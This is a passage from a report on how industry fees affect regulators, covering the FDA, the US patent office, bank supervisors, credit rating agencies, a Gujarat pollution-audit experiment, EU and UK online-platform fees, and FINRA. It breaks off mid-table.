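More recent work gives less reason to think short reviews in themselves make drugs less safe. In Downing's study, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had later safety events at less than half the rate of drugs with longer reviews. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published online in December 2025, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found that among 260 recent drugs, those with reviews longer than 400 days tended to need a safety action sooner. The likely reason is that the FDA finishes sooner when the evidence is clear, so neither result shows that it could safely hurry a difficult case.

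### Warnings and withdrawals before and after the Act

A simpler approach is to compare drugs from before 1992 with later ones. Berndt and colleagues found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn did not change after the Act. The FDA's drug centre and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reported similar results. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black box warnings either. Clark Nardinelli, one of the economists who disputed Carpenter's results, co-wrote that paper.

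Frank and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2014 that new black box warnings and safety withdrawals, taken together, had increased since the Act. Wolfe (2014) highlighted the result in a comment in *The BMJ*.

These comparisons are the weakest evidence on either side. Withdrawals are so rare (only 12 in Grabowski and Wang's sample of 293 drugs) that a steady rate could hide a real increase. A rise in warnings could mean that drugs had become more dangerous, that the FDA had become better at finding problems, or that companies were developing riskier drugs for more serious diseases. In the 1990s the FDA also introduced special programmes for life-threatening illnesses, under which it knowingly accepted more risk. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effects of these programmes from those of the fee law.

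### What patients gained from earlier access

A drug that causes some harm can still do more good than harm, and patients suffer when a useful drug is delayed. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues estimated that the Act as a whole had made producers better off by $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers by $5 billion to $19 billion, for a combined gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

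The consumer figure varies so much because it depends on how much market power companies are assumed to have, meaning how far they can raise prices while a patent protects them from competition. Companies with more market power keep more of the value of an earlier launch, leaving less for patients. Consumers still gain at the low end of the range, but estimates of this kind generally infer a drug's value from what buyers pay, which is risky when neither patients nor doctors can easily judge how well a new drug works.

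Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that haste before holidays and the ends of months and years led to the loss of 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year. They could not measure the benefits to patients who got those drugs sooner, so they left open whether the rush did harm overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, a laxer review might be an improvement.

Philipson's estimate and Carpenter's results can both be right. Cutting a year of waiting could help patients a great deal, while rushing the last few weeks of a difficult review hurts some of them. If so, the FDA could keep most of the benefit and still take more care with the hard cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods another look before final approval.

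### The 2007 safety reform

The 1992 bargain may have affected safety more directly through its limits on spending. Until 2002, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market, where rare side effects appear. Even Grabowski and Wang, who found no harm from faster reviews, proposed considering fees for this work.

The painkiller Vioxx came off the market in 2004, after about five years of use, because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. In 2007 Congress removed the remaining time limit on using fees for safety monitoring. The same act gave the FDA new powers to require companies to run safety studies after approval and to change their labels (Racoosin 2025, conference talk). It set a timetable for negotiating label changes and let the FDA order a change if the company would not agree, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged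 After FDA Amendments Act*. The act also ordered a national system for finding risks in health records, which became Sentinel.

To test whether the reform made a difference, Doernberg and colleagues followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. Of the drugs approved before the reform took effect, 20.7 percent needed a safety action within five years of approval, compared with 14.4 percent of those approved afterwards. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among drugs that needed action within those five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

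The shorter wait is consistent with the new powers working, but the study was not designed to show cause and effect. It also can't separate the effect of the legal powers from that of the extra money. The smaller share of drugs that needed action could mean either that the drugs were safer or that the FDA missed more problems.

The reform shows that Congress can correct a bargain between an agency and the companies that pay it, though this took 15 years and a widely publicised drug withdrawal.

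### Deadlines, fees and capture

Whether deadlines or fees caused the trouble matters for other regulators, because Congress often sets deadlines for agencies without charging fees. In 1988, for instance, it gave the EPA about ten years to re-register 700 pesticide substances, and only later added fees to support the work. A taxpayer-funded FDA with the same deadlines and number of reviewers might have rushed just as much.

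There is little direct evidence that the fees made drugs less safe. After controlling for review speed, Olson found little association between whether a drug came under the fee programme and its side effects. Grabowski and Wang found no significant difference in risk between drugs submitted under the Act and earlier ones. Neither result fully rules out harm from the fees, because companies were paying for speed. The fees gave companies a say in the FDA's goals and gave the FDA a financial reason to meet them. But the fees also paid for reviewers, and a deadline without those reviewers would probably have been worse.

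Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than evidence that deadlines had a harmful side effect. Suppose the public interest requires the FDA to approve a drug once good evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks, and to label the known dangers clearly. Someone alleging capture would have to show that deadlines moved the FDA away from this standard. The near-deadline studies suggest that they may have done so for some drugs. But the FDA had often fallen short of the standard before 1992 too, by delaying good drugs.

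The claim is weakest on intent. Companies sought faster decisions, but so did AIDS activists and, eventually, Senator Kennedy. None of these studies shows that companies wanted reviewers to miss dangers. A company can lose a great deal when its drug turns out to be unsafe, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that some drug makers might regret the results of the deadlines.

Supporting the charge would require evidence from the negotiations, such as companies refusing to give reviewers more time for difficult drugs after the FDA had asked for it on safety grounds. Without such evidence, the deadlines look like an agreement that served companies and most patients but may have made some decisions worse.

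## Regulators whose income depends on their decisions or on keeping those who pay

The FDA keeps a company's application fee whether it approves or rejects the drug. But the US patent office gets more than half of its patent income from fees that only successful applicants pay, so it earns less from refusing a patent than from granting one. Some bank supervisors can also lose fees, because a bank that dislikes its supervisor can switch to another. If industry money makes regulators lenient, it should be most likely to do so at agencies like these, whose income depends on what they decide or which companies stay.

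### How the patent office earned more by granting

An applicant pays the patent office an examination fee when applying, an issue fee if the office grants the patent, and three renewal fees to keep the patent in force. Congress set the examination fee far below cost. In 2011 an average examination cost the office $3,594, but a large company paid $1,090, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013). The issue fee was $1,510. The renewal fees were $980 three and a half years after the grant, $2,480 after seven and a half years, and $4,110 after eleven and a half. Individuals, small firms and non-profits paid half of each fee.

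The office spends very little on issuing a patent or renewing it. Subtracting the average cost of an examination from the fees gives a rough idea of what each outcome was worth to it in 2011:

| Outcome | Large company | Small applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Office refuses the application | –$2,504 | –$3,049 |
| Office grants the patent, owner never renews | –$994 | –$2,294 |
| Office grants the patent, owner renews three times | +$6,576 | +$1,491 |

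Between 1983 and 2010, patent owners renewed about 85 percent of their patents at the first renewal date, 63 percent at the second and 44 percent at the third. At those rates, a large company's patent would bring in an average of roughly $5,700 in renewal fees, which pay for examining other people's applications.

Most of the income from granting a patent comes years later. An office that is short of money this year gains only the issue fee from an extra grant, and has to wait at least three and a half years for more. So the incentive to grant patents only affects managers who plan several years ahead. Frakes and Wasserman think that senior staff with long careers at the office planned that far ahead.

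### Whether the fees changed its decisions

In 1991 the patent office went from covering about half its costs with fees to covering nearly all of them. Frakes and Wasserman used freedom of information requests to get its data on every application for an ordinary patent from 1983 to 2010. They compared patents that were worth different amounts of money to the office, because simply comparing grant rates before and after the change would prove little when the quality of applications also changes over time.

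Owners of semiconductor patents, for example, renewed about 94 percent of them when the first renewal fee was due, while owners of patents on amusement devices renewed about 62 percent. If fees influenced the patent office's decisions, the grant rate for semiconductors should have risen relative to the rate for amusement devices once the office depended on fees. The grant rate for large companies should also have risen relative to the rate for small applicants, because large companies pay double.

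After 1991, a field's patent grant rate rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to another's for every 10 points by which its renewal rate was higher. The grant rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to that for small applicants, when the average was about 70 percent. If fee income explains these changes, Congress's discount for small inventors gave the patent office less financial reason to grant them patents.

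Frakes and Wasserman also examined what might motivate officials to behave this way. Officials who wanted a bigger budget would favour lucrative patents every year, while those who cared about the office's mission would do so only when the office couldn't otherwise cover its costs. The results fit the second motive better, since the advantage to large companies shrank by about four points when the office's finances improved by about a quarter.

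The advantage also varied with whether the office could expect to keep the money. It was about 3 points while Congress was diverting patent fees to other uses, and about 12 points in the years after 2003. The office's finances had also worsened by then, so the study doesn't clearly show whether the advantage grew because the office needed the money or because it could keep it.

Another reason for caution is that the gaps took several years to appear after 1991, a long time for a change in funding to take effect. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the office was unusually well off from 1992 to 1995, when it began collecting the last and largest renewal fee, and so had less need to favour anyone. This explanation is plausible and fits the rest of their argument, but they came to it after seeing the delay. They also checked the obvious alternative explanations and found that the gaps were not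 already growing before 1991, and that the results held when they left out the fields where courts had widened what could be patented in the 1990s.

The study measured a difference between kinds of patent. It did not estimate how many patents the office granted in total because of its fees, and nobody re-examined the patents to see if they were bad. It is also unclear how the pressure reached examiners. One former examiner recalled being encouraged to allow applications when fee income was low, but examiners may also have reacted on their own, since they could lose their overtime in a shortfall.

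Even so, this is better evidence of a funding effect than anything in the drug studies, where deadlines, staffing and fees all changed together. It does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture well, however, because a fee can apparently influence a regulator's decisions without anybody intending it to. Congress wrote the fee schedule. Applicants helped defeat attempts in the early 1990s and in 2002 to raise or restructure the fees, but they seem to have been trying to keep fees low and had no obvious plan to weaken examination.

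The FDA also charges companies every year for approved products, but it sets the total in advance. The patent office's budget depended on a forecast of its fee income, and the forecast rose with the number of patents the office expected to grant and expected owners to renew.

### Banks that can choose their supervisor

An American commercial bank can take a national charter, which puts it under the OCC, or a state charter. A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Banks move between the two systems. JPMorgan Chase switched its lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

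Banks' freedom to choose their supervisor makes leniency hard to measure. If banks under one supervisor take more risks, the supervisor may be lax, or risky banks may have chosen it. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a rule from the 1990s that makes state and federal examiners alternate at many state banks every 12 or 18 months. The timetable determines who examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and grade banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in deep trouble).

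Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners were also more likely to raise it, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The difference was greatest in the grade for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, presumably because the examiners had made them recognise their losses.

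The consequences suggest that state examiners were too lenient, not just that federal examiners were too harsh. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and closing their failed banks cost more. Banks on which the two examiners disagreed more were also more likely to fail later. State examiners became more lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was doing badly, which is when a careful examination is most useful.

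It is unclear how much of state examiners' greater leniency comes from fees, because state and federal examiners differ in many other ways. State banking departments rely on fees from the banks in their state, and *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of the research, reported the suspicion that they cater to those banks as a result. An early version of the study, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), named regulatory capture as part of the explanation. By April 2013, the study attributed the leniency mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and their departments' lack of money and skilled staff. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

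The rotation is therefore strong evidence that some supervisors are more lenient than others, but only weak evidence that fees are the reason. A direct test would compare similar banks that pay their supervisor different amounts. Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) examines the fee question itself, but it was still a working paper three years later, so its findings are worth following up but not settled.

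Like the state departments, the patent office was short of money when it seems to have bent its standards most. An agency with too little money may be lenient because it can't afford to be thorough or because it can't afford to lose a payer, and the two causes need different remedies.

There is some evidence that banks consider leniency when choosing where to operate. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter a state or relocate there were related to how far its examiners differed from federal ones. But few of the banks in the rotation changed charter or moved, and they were no more likely to do so under one examiner than the other. A supervisor might still worry about rare departures, especially if one of its banks is very large.

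### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervised savings banks known as thrifts, which mostly lend for homes. Its budget came from assessments on the thrifts, so its income depended on keeping them under its supervision. Washington Mutual, by far the largest thrift, had about $300 billion in assets. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

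In March 2007 Countrywide, then one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift. This moved a large fee payer from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide ran into trouble within months, and Bank of America agreed to buy it the following January.

Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the failure would have exhausted the federal deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets. They cite the Senate's conclusion that much of the blame lay with late corrective action, after the OTS and the FDIC had disagreed about how to handle the bank. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but the agency did little to force the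 bank to fix them.

This is what you would expect from an agency afraid of upsetting its biggest payer. The agency could have lost more than a tenth of its income if Washington Mutual had changed its charter, and Countrywide had just shown how easily a bank could do that.

The OTS is only one example. It supervised lenders that had concentrated on home loans just before house prices collapsed, so it would have done badly in 2008 however it was funded. Other supervisors did poorly too. Citibank, a national bank under the OCC, needed a government rescue that autumn. Examiners may also delay, no matter who funds their agency, if they gain nothing personally by acting early. The Cato Institute has proposed giving them bonuses tied to the value of the bank's debt and shares and to when they decide to take over a failing bank.

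The OTS had recorded 500 deficiencies, so it knew enough to act sooner. Its fees may well be part of the reason it didn't, though nobody has shown how large a part.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, despite the large institutions that paid its fees. Most of its work passed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) the next year. This left banks with one fewer regulator to choose from, but a national bank unhappy with the OCC can still apply for a state charter.

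### Medicines agencies that industry mostly pays for

Critics of industry funding usually cite the share of an agency's budget it covers. By this measure, medicines regulators should be the worst cases. Demasi (2022) investigated six of them for the medical journal The BMJ in *From FDA to MHRA* and found that the European Union's agency got 20 percent of its money from industry in 1995, 75 percent in 2010 and 89 percent by 2022. The table gives the investigation's figures, which mostly describe 2020 and 2021.

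| Agency | Budget from industry | Decisions on new medicines that were approvals | New drugs approved by a faster route, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |
| United States | 65% | 69% (drug centre), 29% (biologics centre) | 68% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| Britain | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |

The American share is for the human drugs budget, and it has probably risen since. Fees paid for 77 percent of the cost of drug review in 2025, according to the FDA's accounts, which cover a narrower set of work.

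The table fits the critics' argument but is weak evidence for it. The agencies in Britain, the European Union and Australia get more than 85 percent of their money from industry and approve nearly every application, while those in Canada and the United States get less of their money from industry and approve a smaller share of applications. Five agencies are very few to infer a trend from, and approval rates are a poor measure of leniency. A company often applies in the largest markets first. If the FDA turns the drug down, the company may never apply in Australia, so the Australian agency will see mostly drugs that have already been approved elsewhere. Companies also withdraw weak applications before a decision more often at some agencies than at others, and a withdrawal may not count as a refusal.

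The other columns fit the critics' theory badly. Australia's agency had the highest share of industry money but approved only 20 percent of its new drugs by a faster route. The FDA had one of the lowest shares and used faster routes the most. The FDA's two centres also differed more in their use of these routes, at 69 percent against 29, than its drug centre differed from Britain. Industry fees help to pay for both centres, and the share of the budget that comes from fees is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

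Australia's agency told Demasi that its funding was not a conflict of interest, and that its fees are prescribed in legislation and published. That is a fair answer to the concern that a company could bargain over its own fees, but a legislature can still prescribe a fee that rewards approval, as Congress did for patents.

The sociologist Donald Light, whom Demasi interviewed, called funding like Australia's a fundamental conflict of interest and said that doctors and patients could no longer trust drug regulators. Seven specialists in drug development disagreed in a letter responding to The BMJ's *From FDA to MHRA* (2022). They thought the British agency did a difficult job outstandingly well and warned that badly judged strictness also kills patients by keeping useful drugs from them. All seven declared work, funding or shares connected with the industry, yet they agreed with Demasi that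 adequate public funding would be better than relying too heavily on companies' fees.

A British parliamentary committee had put the concern more precisely in 2005, when it feared that the country's medicines agency might lose sight of public health "as it seeks to win fee income from the companies". Britain then belonged to the European Union, where a company using certain approval procedures can pick which national agency leads the assessment, so an agency that wanted the work had to attract applicants. American banks have a similar choice of regulator. Competing for fees is a more specific danger than receiving a high share of income from industry.

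Researchers could get better evidence by comparing agencies' decisions on the same drug, since companies submit largely the same trial results to several agencies. This would show whether the agencies with the most to gain from the applicant are the most lenient. Researchers could also follow one agency as fees become a larger share of its income, as happened at the European Union's agency after 1995, and check whether it began to accept weaker trials or whether more of the drugs it approved later proved unsafe. They could also use an agency's accounts to see how refusing a drug affects its income. If there is no effect, the agency has little financial reason to approve a bad drug, even if 96 percent of its income comes from fees.

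### Which features of a fee carry the risk

Three features of a fee help show what an agency stands to lose by being strict. The share of its budget that comes from industry is easy to find and quote, but it is a poor guide to that loss. The table applies the three features to regulators discussed so far.

| Regulator | Does income change with the decision? | Do a few payers dominate? | Can a payer go elsewhere? |
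|---|---|---|---|
| Patent office | Yes, a grant brings in more than a refusal | No | No |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Only if it closed a thrift | Yes | Yes |
| FDA drug review | Hardly, because the FDA sets the total in advance | Less so: about 2,800 products pay | Only by giving up American sales |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | Less so: 95 reactors pay equal annual fees | No |

Fees that depend on the regulator's decision seem to be the most dangerous kind, and the evidence of harm is strongest for them. They can bias decisions even when no single payer is powerful. The patent office received about 260,000 applications a year, so hardly any applicant could have pressured it, but small differences in how much income each patent would bring the office still seem to have shifted its decisions.

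A fee payer threatens a regulator's independence mainly when it provides a large share of the regulator's income and can also move to another regulator. A state banking department loses little income when one small bank leaves, and a reactor owner who pays over $5 million a year can't move a plant to another regulator. The OTS had a payer that was both large and able to leave. The evidence for this danger is thinner, since it rests mainly on one agency's failure and on bank studies that can't isolate the effect of fees. Still, an agency that could lose an eighth of its income if one payer left would probably take that into account.

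Relying on a few payers can cause trouble even when none of them can leave, because one may shrink or go out of business. The agency must then cut its work, charge the others more or find the money elsewhere. The more it needs the money, the more tempted it probably is to raise it through leniency. A patent office had little reason to favour large companies while its finances were healthy, but the same fee schedule became a problem when money ran short.

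## Ways to charge companies without letting them choose or reward their examiner

A company that applies for a US patent pays for the examination but can't take its application to a rival office. A bank that sells bonds pays for their credit rating and can also choose the rating agency. Ratings issued in the years before 2008 show what can go wrong when the same party pays and chooses the examiner.

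### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. US rules relied heavily on ratings. For instance, ratings helped determine how much capital a bank had to hold, and some pension funds could not buy anything rated below "investment grade". The issuer, who sells the debt, therefore badly needed a good rating.

Before the financial crisis, investment banks bundled risky home loans into securities and sold many of them with AAA ratings, the highest grade, from credit rating agencies. Investors had historically expected to lose less than 0.05 percent on AAA investments. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Levin, 2010), a senator's opening statement at a hearing on the agencies, reports that by April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93 percent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91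 percent of those issued in 2007. Between 2002 and 2007, the three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products.

Levin's subcommittee had internal emails from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two biggest agencies. One S&P analyst complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share" (Alt-A loans are a grade safer than subprime). Bankers pressed the agencies to remove analysts who resisted them, and the agencies sometimes kept those analysts off deals.

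Payment was one problem among several. The rating agencies had little data on the new kinds of mortgage, ignored widespread fraud by lenders and had too few staff for the volume of work. An agency funded by taxpayers could have made the same mistakes. But when S&P adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities in July 2006, it chose not to retest those it had already rated. Levin thought this was because downgrades would have angered issuers and investors.

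An earlier change at S&P allows a cleaner test. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and the gap disappeared once it charged issuers. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency has the most reason to please the issuer.

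Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. S&P may have been too harsh before. Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest, because investors care about the ratings of bonds they hold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favour their clients' positions, though less so when sophisticated investors are watching the rated company.

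In 2010 Congress tried instead to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agency. The law, in U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, required the SEC to study the problem and then set up a system for assigning agencies to complex products such as mortgage securities, but it let the SEC decide what was "necessary or appropriate". In December 2012 the SEC reported on three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing rule on conflicts of interest, or paying agencies in some other way. It recommended only a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 and never set up the assignment system.

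Issuers therefore still choose who rates them. Critics argue that neither an agency's fear for its reputation nor the risk of penalties is enough to offset this (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025). Nobody knows how well assigned ratings would have worked on Wall Street, but a similar idea had already been tested on factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send its regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

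Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

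- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

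Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put the figure at 59 percent. The auditors had cheated by placing most plants just inside the limit, where a reading would attract little attention.

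| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

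The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this moderate difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

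Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was already much more willing to punish extreme violations, so accurate audits gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found a plant above ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where they found one at less than one and a half times the limit.

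The experiment tested the four parts of the new rules as a package, so its results don't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher pay or pass some of it back to the factory. With checks alone, auditors who depended on repeat business would still have a reason to seem lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

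There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked their work elsewhere. The experiment did not randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the differences.

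It also left open who would pay into the pool in practice. The researchers raised the money themselves, and the factories under the new rules paid nothing for their audits. The auditors should have behaved the same way if the factories had been charged, provided that no factory's bill depended on its audit report. But the factories might then have fought the charge or the whole system.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them. The method suits pollution well because a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later. A bond rating would be harder to check because a default may take years. The researchers suggest assigning examiners for more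 than a year when they need a long time to learn a company's business.

### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on illegal content and other online risks, puts the European Commission in charge of supervising the largest platforms and search engines. The companies that run them pay the Commission an annual fee and have no say in who examines them. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides the total roughly in proportion to each service's monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023). A company with a profit of €10 billion would therefore pay at most €5 million, and a company with no profit would pay nothing.

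The money is set aside for supervision. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024) puts the first round of charges at €45.2 million. In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million for the following year's work. Every provider paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission spent €15.7 million less than it expected in 2025, mostly because it hired staff later than planned and bought fewer services. The surplus counts towards its costs for 2027.

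Companies can't bargain over this fee with an examiner, but they can challenge the formula in court. Meta and TikTok challenged the first year's bills, arguing that the charges were disproportionate and based on flawed calculations, according to Digital Watch's *Meta and TikTok contest the EU's compliance charges*. One dispute was about how to count users. Platforms had used different methods, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates with data from two outside firms.

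On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set both companies' fees. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everybody, but ruled that it should have put the method in a *delegated act* instead of attaching it to each company's bill. A delegated act is a more formal kind of rule. The Commission must consult national experts on it, and the European Parliament and member governments can object to it.

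The court did not order a refund. It found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and reasoned that repaying the fees at once could leave the Commission without enough money for supervision. The old decisions therefore stay in effect until the Commission replaces them, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final.

The Commission appealed against both judgments (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026). More companies then sued over later bills. Their objections included the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the cap (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). By the end of March 2026, eleven cases were open, including the two appeals, involving six companies: Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the adult site Stripchat.

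These lawsuits have not stopped the funding or, apparently, made the Commission timid. In 2025 it opened several new investigations and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on the social network X. One fine doesn't show that the Commission is strict enough, but a platform that dislikes its decisions can't reduce the supervision budget by refusing to pay or, as a thrift could before 2008, by switching supervisors.

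### Ofcom's online safety fees

Britain chose a simpler formula for its Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, charges companies whose regulated services earned at least £250 million worldwide, unless they earned less than £10 million from British users. Each company pays the same percentage of its relevant revenue, which Ofcom sets by dividing its online safety costs by the total relevant revenue of all the companies that must pay. The fees must equal those costs, and any excess or shortfall carries over to the next year, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025).

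Ofcom planned a rate between 0.02 and 0.03 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At those rates, a company at the £250 million threshold would owe £50,000 to £75,000, and one with £10 billion of relevant revenue would owe £2 million to £3 million. Ofcom set the final rate and sent its first invoices in October 2026.

The government, not Ofcom, sets the threshold. In the letter *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (Kendall, 2025), the technology secretary accepted Ofcom's recommended figure of £250 million. Companies therefore have less to bargain over with the officials who supervise them.

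The British fee depends on revenue, so a company can't escape it by making a loss, as it can in the EU. But Ofcom has to rely on companies to work out how much of their revenue comes from the regulated parts of their services. More than 40 providers sent figures for the first year. Some left out evidence or details of their services, and Ofcom had to use its legal powers to demand more information. A company that understates its revenue shifts part of its fee to the other companies without changing Ofcom's total income, so they have an interest in accurate figures too.

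The British system is too new for anyone to know whether it affects Ofcom's decisions. It at least avoids the incentive that distorted patent examination, because Ofcom earns the same whether it clears a company or finds it at fault.

### A private regulator that its members pay for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some proposals for AI oversight would copy, is a private non-profit that inspects and disciplines US brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join. Even a very large firm can't pressure FINRA by threatening to leave, as a bank sometimes can with its regulator, because it would lose most of its business.

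FINRA's board sets the fees, which depend mainly on a firm's revenue, its number of registered staff and how much it trades. The law requires the fees to be reasonable and fairly divided. FINRA must file every change with the SEC. Changes to members' fees usually take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days and begin a fuller review.

FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry members: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officials for serious failures.

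Critics object that brokers pay for FINRA and elect part of its board, so it has reason to go easy on them. Defenders reply that outsiders hold most board seats, brokers can't leave, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which if anything would tempt it to be too strict, but its policy is to keep fine money out of staff pay.

FINRA's record doesn't settle whether funding by brokers makes an examiner lenient. In 2009 a committee appointed by its board reported on how FINRA's examiners had missed Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. The examiners had received warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005 but had not investigated them properly, partly because they doubted that the products he sold fell under their authority. This looks like the leniency critics fear, but it is hard to blame broker funding when the SEC, a public agency whose budget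 Congress sets, also failed for years to act on warnings about Stanford and about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud.

FINRA has also faced the opposite complaint, that a private body has too much power over the firms that pay it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The case suggests that FINRA is willing to expel a paying member. It also suggests that when a private examiner has the power to close a business, a government agency must make the final decision, which limits how much of this work a legislature can hand to an industry body.

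### What each design protects against

Most of these designs stop companies from rewarding a lenient examiner. They do less to stop companies from bargaining over the examiner's goals, because somebody still has to decide what the examiner looks for and how long the examination may take.

| Design | Bargained goals | Income dependence | Threat of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of examiners | Little effect | A lenient reputation wins no extra work | A company can't dismiss its examiner |
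| Fixed pay from a central pool | Little effect | Pay is the same whatever the examiner finds | Depends on who fills the pool |
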